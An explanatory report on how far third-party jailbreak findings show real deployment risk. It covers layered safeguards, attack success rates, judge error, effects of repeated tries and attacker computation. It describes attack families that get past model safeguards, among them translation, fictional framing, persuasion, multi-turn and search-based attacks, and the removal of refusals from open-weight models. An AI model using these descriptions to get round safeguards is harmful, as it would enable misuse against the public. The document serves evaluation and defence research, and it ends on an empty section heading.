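# How much a third-party jailbreak finding reveals about real deployment risk

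## What a jailbreak finding shows, and what deployment risk means

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces behaviour the developer meant to block. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, such as training a model to decline dangerous requests or suspending customers who keep making them. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put safeguards on their most capable models because the knowledge that helps a biology student or a network engineer can also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Nobody has yet built safeguards that work against every prompt. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train their models against known attacks and attackers come up with new ones.

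Much of what the public knows about jailbreaks comes from third parties, meaning anyone who tests a model without being its developer, such as academics, bounty hunters, evaluation firms, government institutes and other AI companies. Like developers, they do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. When a third party succeeds, the result is a finding, a report that a specific technique got specific outputs from a specific model under specific conditions. Deployment risk is the expected harm from the model in actual use, and it depends on who attacks, how often and with what result. A finding can be anything from strong evidence about deployment risk to almost none.

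### The layers around a deployed model

A request to a commercial model usually has to get through several safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible arrangement for a hypothetical developer. The developer first controls access by checking customers' identities, so that a banned user cannot easily return under another name. An input classifier, a separate automated system, then checks each request and rejects those it classifies as dangerous. The remaining requests reach the model, which is itself trained to refuse dangerous requests. An output classifier checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Monitoring continues after the conversation, and repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension and then a ban. In serious cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.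 The developer also pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they report, and retrains the model and the classifiers on them every 24 hours.

Real deployments look broadly similar. OpenAI lists safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual accounts, and access based on trust in the customer as safeguards against cyber misuse of its GPT-5.5 model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. The industry calls stacking imperfect measures "defence in depth".

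The layers make the phrase "bypassed the safeguards" ambiguous. A prompt may get past the model's refusal training while the output classifier still cuts off the answer. Another prompt may get past both, but the account that sent it may be banned the next day. The outer layers can make a large difference. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Two researchers could therefore run the same prompts, one on the bare model and one on the full product, and accurately report very different results. OpenAI warns that its model-level results for GPT-5.5 leave out the other layers, so it expects lower violation rates in production.

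Relying too heavily on the outer layers would be a mistake. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, notes that most of them do not defeat current production classifiers. But it also points to Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for a working prompt by repeated trial. This attack gets past deployed safeguards and leaves the model's abilities nearly intact.

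If a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone can run it on their own machine, with no classifier and no account to ban. Someone who gets past the refusal training of such a model has therefore got past nearly every safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests safeguards for leading developers, describes in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* how basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from these models. The developer cannot repair copies that it doesn't host.

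### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also vary in scope, from narrow ones that work on one or a few requests to universal ones that work across a wide range. The difference matters most to an attacker with a long project. Someone with a narrow jailbreak who needs fifty answers may have to find a new jailbreak at every step, whereas a universal one takes little effort to reuse.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a lesser category, the minor jailbreak. Classifiers cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak bypasses only the blocks in this margin. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in this category. It has an obvious interest in that label, but whether or not the label is right, a developer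 that sets its classifiers more cautiously blocks more harmless requests and so creates more opportunities for bypasses that give an attacker nothing of value. A strict model can therefore accumulate jailbreak findings that a lax model would not, because the lax model would answer the same requests without a jailbreak. OpenAI makes a similar trade, reporting that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models but add some friction.

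The word "universal" has no settled meaning. Clymer and colleagues reserve it for an automatic procedure that turns any question into a prompt that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains of misuse. Under that rule, a technique that works on 80% of the questions about explosives qualifies even if it never works for chemical weapons or hacking.

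AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had ever tested. This is alarming in one way, but if a skilled team nearly always succeeds, another success should hardly change anyone's estimate of how dangerous a particular model is. A finding is more informative when it reports how long the team needed, what it got out of the model, and what would have hindered someone less skilled.

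### What a report contains, and what it leaves out

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is a fairly typical third-party report. It tests two named models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study's web page, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that there were hundreds of thousands of attempts and that three other models re-examined each apparent success and ruled on it by majority vote. Most successes came from attacks that adapt their prompts over repeated tries, while disguising the text in a fixed way almost never worked.

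So a reader learns the model, the technique, the number of tries and the judge, but many reports include less. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, since the same model reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. Recipients also said it is critical to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, but only two of the forms include this question.

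A judge can usually tell whether a model complied, but it is harder to establish whether the instructions would work. AISI cautions that compliance in its own results may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Outsiders often cannot check this, since responsible researchers hold back the details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, withholds its exact prompts and attack configurations to avoid helping attackers. Only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence.

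### From a bypass to harm

The sentence "researchers have jailbroken this model" can carry three different claims:

- a safeguard can be bypassed;
- the bypass yields something dangerous;
- harm in the world is now more likely.

A transcript can show whether the bypass works. Judging whether the output is dangerous takes someone who knows the field, and often a comparison with what the model produces without safeguards. A claim about real-world harm requires facts about attackers, their alternatives and the remaining defences, which no transcript contains. Longpre and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a flaw, which is a set of conditions that allows someone to violate a safety or security policy, and an incident, which is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. In their terms, a jailbreak finding documents a flaw. Conflating claims about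 the bypass, its output and real-world harm has practical consequences. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026 after the US government responded to one such finding with export controls.

Suppose a tenant films herself slipping the latch on her apartment building's front door with a supermarket loyalty card. The film proves that the latch is bad, but not that burglary has become more likely. Each flat has its own deadbolt, a caretaker sits in the lobby until midnight, and the back garage door has been open since spring, so anyone could already have got into the stairwell. But the manufacturer may have sold the same latch to four hundred other buildings, some with no caretaker and flimsy inner doors, where the flaw could put tenants at serious risk.

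The latch flaw is equally severe in all of these buildings, but the risk differs from building to building. Severity is how bad a flaw is by its own properties, whether or not anyone exploits it, and this one takes two seconds and no skill to exploit. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so a severity rating provides at most part of what a risk estimate needs. Computer security has long kept the two separate, at least officially. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and NIST, the US standards agency, states on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

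For a jailbreak finding to lead to harm that would not have happened anyway, all of the following must hold.

1. **Someone who wants to do harm obtains the technique.** They may read about it, buy it or rediscover it.
2. **They make it work.** It has to succeed on the version and through the channel they can reach, after whatever repairs the developer has made since the report.
3. **The output is correct and useful to them.** Researchers have measured a "jailbreak tax", a loss of ability that comes with the jailbreak itself. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that the tax shrinks as models grow more capable. On biology benchmarks, Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost very little under nearly all attacks, although reasoning-heavy tasks still tended to suffer. This condition is getting easier to meet.
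4. **They could not have got the same help elsewhere.** A textbook, a search engine or a less guarded model may do just as well. If so, harm may still follow, but the jailbreak did not add to it. Bengio and colleagues call the added part marginal risk.
5. **Nobody stops them.** Classifiers may catch a later request, or the developer may close the account. Clymer and colleagues admit that their argument for safeguards is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and one can see why: a ban after the twentieth question is no use if three were enough.
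6. **They carry out the rest of the attack.** Answers from a model don't buy materials, choose a target or keep a nervous amateur at work for months. Clymer and colleagues do not even count an effort as a misuse attempt unless a novice has put more than two weeks into it.

If any one of these six conditions fails, the finding adds no harm through that attacker. The overall risk can still be large, partly because the conditions are not independent. A well-funded group with good engineers is likely to obtain the technique, get it working, evade the bans and complete the attack, so multiplying six separately guessed probabilities will underestimate the risk from that group. The overall risk also depends on how many people try and how severe the harm would be, so a small chance of an epidemic can outweigh a near-certainty of petty fraud.

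### When testers find nothing

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known jailbreak techniques and found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This does not guarantee security, as they note, because they left out every method that adjusts its attack in response to the live target, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

Other testers did break two of those models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that elicited prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's own documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those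 attacks, so FAR.AI's clean result may partly reflect the fixes. AISI still expected further red teaming to find similar methods. A null result is best read as covering only the attacks tried, within the testers' budget, at the time of the test.

Good results on ordinary safety tests are even weaker evidence, because those tests mostly state harmful requests plainly. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight systems the same harmful requests twice, once plainly and once inside a known jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Unsafe answers became more frequent even for indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation, where plain requests had rarely produced any. Three systems did better under attack than without it. That might be real robustness, or a system might have failed to interpret the disguised request or refused because of the jailbreak's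 form, regardless of the content. The benchmark covers only single text prompts, not long conversations, images or models that use tools.

Sometimes there are no findings because nobody looked for jailbreaks, or because those who knew of them didn't disclose them. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that channels for reporting flaws existed, and there is little sign that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Criminals with a working jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret, since developers are more likely to fix it if it becomes public.

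## Attack success rate: what the number estimates

When testers do get past a model's safeguards, they usually sum up the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds. Four ingredients go into it:

- a set of n harmful requests;
- an attack, which turns each request into one or more prompts;
- a model, running with particular settings, which answers the prompts;
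- a judge, which may be a person, a keyword filter or another AI model, and which gives each request a verdict J of 1 (success) or 0 (failure).

The ASR is the average verdict:

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

If the judge returns 1 for 30 of 50 requests, the ASR is 60%. Despite the name, this is usually the share of requests that succeeded, not the share of attempts. An attack may try the same request ninety times, and the request counts as a success if the judge accepts even one answer.

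The ASR estimates the probability that this attack, with this many tries, gets this model, at these settings, to misbehave on a request of this kind. The fifty requests stand in for all the harmful requests the tester cares about, and the judge's rulings on whether the model misbehaved stand in for correct ones. A tester who allows more tries, picks easier requests or counts vaguer answers as misbehaviour is estimating a different probability, even if the model hasn't changed.

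### When two rates can be compared

People mostly use ASRs to compare an old model with a new one, or one company's safeguards with another's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a comparison is meaningful if the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each ASR measures the probability it is meant to measure, which they call measurement validity.

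Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive, against 40% on the standard treatment. The first rate is higher, but the claim that the drug is better also concerns future patients and assumes that survival is the right thing to measure, rather than side effects or cost. And if the 65% were a two-year survival rate and the 40% a three-year rate, the comparison would be worthless, however many patients took part. Medical researchers would be unlikely to make this mistake, but they found the equivalent in well-cited jailbreak papers.

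Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack. But they collected 392 answers per request for the new attack and counted the request as a success if any one of them succeeded, while the older attack got only one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so much of the gap may come from the number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the new attack and counted a single answer per request, its success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting.

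They also took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent each one to Llama 2 fifty times, with the model's randomness turned up but no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so even these figures aren't strictly comparable, but a jailbreak adds little if it does no better than asking the same question fifty times without one.

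The argument applies only to attack success rates. Red teaming can also provide what Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof. A single transcript in which a model explains something truly dangerous matters whatever the success rate is.

### The same attack at 96% and at 2.7%

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured how much such choices change the attack success rate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench, a popular test set. Three judges assessed the answers. A keyword filter counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A risk scorer, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, counted any answer it scored above 0.5. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether each answer was a refusal and rated how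 specific and convincing it was.

The table gives the ASR for three of the attacks, and the mean for all eight, over the three models together.

| Attack | Keyword filter | Risk scorer | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

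The translation attack ranked first under two of the judges and last under Qwen3-30B. The reason seems to be that many answers neither refused nor helped. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest. The risk scorer counted none of the fiction attack's requests as successful, while Qwen3-30B counted more than a third.

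The number of tries mattered too. On Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewriting the request beat the fiction attack by 64% to 32% when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack got one. With a limit of five answers for both, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. (The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.)

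Finally, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded under any judge. With 100 answers per request, the ASR was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. One author also checked the answers by hand, using admittedly informal criteria, and got about 42%. So judge error explains much of the 100%, but probably not all of it. A single refusal from this model is therefore weak evidence that it will keep refusing.

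The models in this study are small, and two are old. The team ran the full experiment only once, and nobody systematically checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts. The study therefore can't show how large these effects are for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. But the 93-point gap between judges is far too large to be explained by the choice of fifty requests.

Even one attack with one judge can have several defensible ASRs. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports results for nine versions of a single attack on the open model Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 69% of requests and the average across versions was 39.7%, but at least one version succeeded on 88% of requests. Researchers tend to publish the best version's rate, which overstates the success of a version picked at random and understates the success of an attacker who tries all nine.

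### The choice of test requests

A list of supposedly harmful requests may include many that are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of the big AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with up to 94% in some categories. These rates overstate how often the models helped with something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the list includes requests for tips on adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge their subscribers. They checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed.

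Other lists have different faults. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520, so an attack that happens to work on bombs is counted as succeeding two dozen times. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of AdvBench's requests are near-copies of another request in the set. Souly, Lu and colleagues also found questions in other sets that no model could answer, such as one that asks for a cancer diagnosis from "these symptoms" without listing any.

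Golchin and Wetter's main criticism is that AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard set, are full of phrases like "steal" and "without getting caught", which few real attackers would type. When they removed the giveaway words but kept the intent of each request, the average attack success rate over ten models rose from about 4% to almost 88% on AdvBench, and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench. The rewording is itself a kind of jailbreak, so the low figures are not exactly wrong, but they measure how models respond to requests that openly state a bad intent.

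Harmless requests in the test set push the ASR up and crude ones push it down, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which has happened. For deployment risk, the best test set would be a sample of what real attackers send. Chouldechova and colleagues note that requests from actual use would also make it possible to compare rates between different kinds of harm. Otherwise, a difference in rates may only mean that the test requests for one kind were easier. But the developer holds the logs, so a third party usually has to use invented requests.

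### Judge error

A judge can err in two ways. It can accept a failed attack, and the share of failures it accepts is its false positive rate (FPR). It can also miss a real success, and the share of successes it recognises is its true positive rate (TPR). If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 5% of 1,000 requests, and the judge recognizes every success but wrongly accepts 10% of failures. The judge then passes all 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. The measured ASR is 14.5%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the 145 reported successes are false. The same judge would report an ASR of 10% for an attack that never worked.

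False positives distort the measured success rate less when attacks often succeed. At a true rate of 50%, this judge would produce a measured rate of 55%, which is close enough for most purposes. The distortion is worst for well-protected models, because nearly all attacks on them fail and the judge can mistakenly count each failed attack as a success.

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so using the same judge throughout does not make a comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%. They also cite a published case in which the choice of judge reversed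 the order of two models. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while with a ChatGPT judge it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

The judges that researchers use today vary widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks each request into sub-questions and grades the answer to each. It counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. Judges that give one overall verdict did noticeably worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 labelled answers. A model trained specifically for judging caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. These judges would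 produce very different ASRs from the same answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports even worse results. Compared with more than 6,000 human labels, the judges it tested did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR dropped to last place after correction for false positives. However, humans labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and probably explains much of the difference from Mu's results.

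The hard cases do matter for attacks that try many times and keep the best answer, because every extra try is another chance for the judge to slip. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts just 1% of failures, with 50 chances per request, would credit an attack with 39.5% of the requests even if it never worked. (This assumes that the errors are independent.)

Judge error can also make a model look safer than it is. Timm and colleagues checked their leaderboard's automated judge against 600 human labels. The judge agreed with 89.0% of the labels and counted few failed attacks as successes (at most 4.6% for any model), but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At the biology rate, an attack that worked on 80% of biology questions would score only about 54%, below the 75% the leaderboard requires for a universal jailbreak.

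For judges that raise too many false alarms, Gao proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. In the worked example, precision is 50/145, or about 34%, and the correction brings the ASR from 14.5% back to 5%. But precision depends on how common successes are. On a test set where half the answers were harmful, the same judge's precision would be 91%, giving a corrected ASR of 13.2%. It is safer to measure the two error rates and solve the formula for α, which here gives (14.5 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 5%. Even this works only if the error rates hold for the model and attack being tested.

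### Scores instead of verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict treats a vague paragraph and a complete manual as the same thing. StrongREJECT, the test that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was an influential attempt to do better. They had tried to reproduce a report that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Their judge therefore scores each answer as

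score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but has no useful content. On 1,361 answers that people also graded, a keyword filter's scores were on average 0.48 higher than the human scores, and StrongREJECT's were 0.01 higher. Nguyen and colleagues took their instructions for Qwen3-30B from StrongREJECT.

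More recent work adapts the criteria to the type of harm, because truth matters for a poison recipe but hardly for hate speech. *SceneJailEval*, a method Jiang, Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, sorts each exchange into one of 14 scenarios. It first decides whether the exchange is a jailbreak and then rates the harm from 0 to 5, using up to four dimensions: the content's authenticity, its specificity, the severity of the possible consequences and the number of people they could affect. Ten experts set the weights of the dimensions for each scenario.

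Measuring harm separately from frequency can be informative. On GPT-4o, 25% of the sexual-content requests succeeded, compared with 17% of those on political agitation and elections, but the average harm score was 0.63 for both, so the successful political answers were individually worse. Jiang and colleagues report an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and the share of successes found) of about 0.92 on their own data. The scores of 0.82 and 0.83 on two data sets from other teams are perhaps a fairer indication, since experts had labelled Jiang and colleagues' data by the method's own criteria.

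Such scores still leave a lot out. A convincing answer may be wrong, and *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the "successes" in several common data sets failed a correctness check, although all 77 in one set passed. SceneJailEval does rate authenticity, but the rater is a language model rather than a chemist who could test the answer in a laboratory. Its severity and reach ratings describe what the content could do in principle, not how likely anyone is to use it that way.

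For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that the answers would be easy to check and safe to publish. This is sensible, but a model can therefore get a perfect score without giving an attacker anything that an hour of searching would not.

### Where ASR works well

ASR is still useful, partly because it is cheap to measure. In 2024, Souly and colleagues could already run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Developers can measure ASR after every small update to a model, but they could not have experts read thousands of answers each time.

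ASR is also repeatable, and most of the problems above shrink when a tester tracks one system over time with the same requests, attacks, number of tries and judge. If the judge's error rates stay constant and it accepts successes more often than failures, the measured ASR moves in the same direction as the true rate, by (TPR − FPR) times the change. Suppose a repair cuts the true rate in the worked example from 5% to 1%. The measured ASR falls from 14.5% to 10.9%, which correctly shows that the repair helped but makes an 80% reduction look like about 25%.

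A measured attack success rate (ASR) is good enough for a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. If the ASR jumps from 11% to 30% after an update, somebody should find out why, even if the true figures differ. Anthropic's test of its constitutional classifiers is informative for a similar reason. The ASR was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, and a drop that large on one model is hard to attribute to the judge.

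Chouldechova and colleagues warn that repeating a fixed protocol does not guarantee a valid comparison, because a development team may have trained the new version on the test itself, perhaps without knowing it. The ASR then falls although the model is no safer on other requests. An update may also change how the model phrases its refusals, which may change the judge's error rates. Testers can guard against both problems by keeping some requests private and rechecking the judge on each version. They also need to add new attacks, since a model may still pass a test of last year's jailbreaks long after attackers have found better ones.

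## Attacker effort: tries, computation, money and skill

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an attack works, but not how much effort a success takes. That effort includes attempts, computation, money, time and skill. It matters for deployment risk because far more people can spend an evening and a few dollars on an attack than can do a month of specialist work.

### One rate, many curves

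Suppose one try at a harmful request works with probability p, and the tries are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. A try fails with probability 1 − p, and N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

success after N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 1%, this gives about 10% after ten tries, 63% after a hundred and practically 100% after a thousand.

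But a published ASR is an average over many requests, and repeated tries can raise it by very different amounts on two models that start with the same average. Suppose models A and B both have a single-try ASR of 1%. On model A, every request has a 1% chance of working on each try, while on model B, one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. After 100 tries per request, the ASR is 63% on model A and still 1% on model B.

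Running the test twice would show the difference. On either model, about ten of 1,000 requests would succeed each time. On model B the same ten would succeed in both runs, while on model A the two sets would probably not overlap. Readers can see this only if the testers publish which requests succeeded on each run.

These two models are the extremes. For a given single-try ASR, repeated tries raise the success rate most when all requests are equally hard, and not at all when each request either always works or never does. A single-try ASR of 1% can therefore become anything from 1% to 63% after 100 tries.

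The same caution applies to current figures. The testing company Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards break on a single attempt. In early December 2026, it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, and Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% and 6.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra clearly does better on a single attempt, but after a hundred independent tries per request, its chemical weapons rate could have stayed the same or risen to 76%.

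How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wanted twenty particular answers could expect to get them all from model A in about 2,000 tries. They would almost certainly never get most of them from model B, however many times they tried, but any they did get would come on the first try.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Testers could measure the whole curve by trying every request thousands of times, but that is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that predicts the later part of the curve from the early part. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average probability is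 a/(a + b). Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives

ASR after N tries = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, which most statistics software can calculate. When a = 1, the formula simplifies to N/(b + N). The smaller a is, the more requests have a success probability close to zero, and the more slowly the ASR grows with further tries.

The table compares four hypothetical models, all with a single-try ASR of 1%.

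| How the 1% is spread over requests | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 9.6% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
| Beta distribution, a = 1, b = 99 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| Beta distribution, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| 1% of requests always work, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

After ten tries, the first three models are still hard to tell apart. After a thousand, they are nothing alike.

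Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR after 1,000 tries and compared the prediction with the measured value. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The obvious alternative, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points.

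The simple method does badly because it treats a request that has failed 100 times as impossible. A request with a true success probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing all of its first 100 tries, but more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. SABER uses the requests that succeeded once or twice to infer that some of those with no successes would have worked eventually. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the measured ASR after 1,000 tries was 92.6%. The simple method predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

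Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower ASR than another after a single try but a higher one by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks, or of models, may therefore hold only for the number of tries at which it was measured.

The method relies on strong assumptions that tries are independent, that each request keeps the same success probability throughout, and that real attackers ask for things much like the test requests. The Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as tries increase. If a safeguard always blocks some requests, the true ASR levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula with a fixed share of unbreakable requests, but a test of a hundred tries can't distinguish a request that never works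 from one that works once in a million tries. The two models they tested are also much easier to break than today's best-protected ones, and the judge's errors accumulate with every extra try.

Attackers can also put more effort into each try. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 closed models, compares single-prompt attacks with attacks over several turns of conversation. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5. It fell on three Amazon Nova models, perhaps because a longer exchange gives the safeguards more information. A reader could not have predicted these changes from the single-prompt rates.

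### Computation instead of tries

Counting tries ignores differences in the effort behind each one. One attack may send a ready-made text while another does hours of calculation first. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer does when it runs a model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 250-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion operations.

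The idea of measuring attacker effort comes from cryptography, where engineers describe a cipher's strength by the work needed to break it. They accept that a cipher can be broken, as long as breaking it takes more effort than it is worth. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues draw what they call risk-compute curves, which plot the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request. They also report how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests.

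They ran three attacks on ten small open-weight models, with at most ten queries per request. The least demanding attack uses fixed templates. The second has another model rewrite the prompt after each failure. The third and most demanding calculates a text from the target's internal numbers, so it needs the model's weights.

On one 8-billion-parameter model that had not had any safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten queries, so their attack success rates were identical. But the third attack needed 59.3 trillion operations per request to succeed on half the requests, compared with 9.2 trillion for the templates.

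Larger models resisted the third attack, which takes more computation, much better than they resisted the templates. The largest Qwen2.5 model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The computation needed to succeed on half of the requests rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for the third attack, but only 2.8-fold for the templates. With ten queries, the templates still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model. An attacker would choose the templates, so the 20-fold increase gives little protection.

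More training did not always make models harder to break either. In the Tulu 3 family, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of instruction training and 90% after the last. Additional safety training slightly increased the computation needed to break a Qwen3 model with templates, but it raised the third attack's ASR from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the safety training used prompts in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings this attack produces. The computation needed also varied about fivefold between types of harm on the same model.

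In absolute terms, all of these attacks took little computation. The longest runs took up to ten hours on a single graphics card for 200 requests, or about three minutes per request, which wouldn't deter anyone. The curves are useful for comparing attacks and models, but they don't show that any of these models takes much computation to break. Measuring computation also leaves out the attacker's knowledge and access, which are probably scarcer than graphics cards.

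### The price of a universal jailbreak

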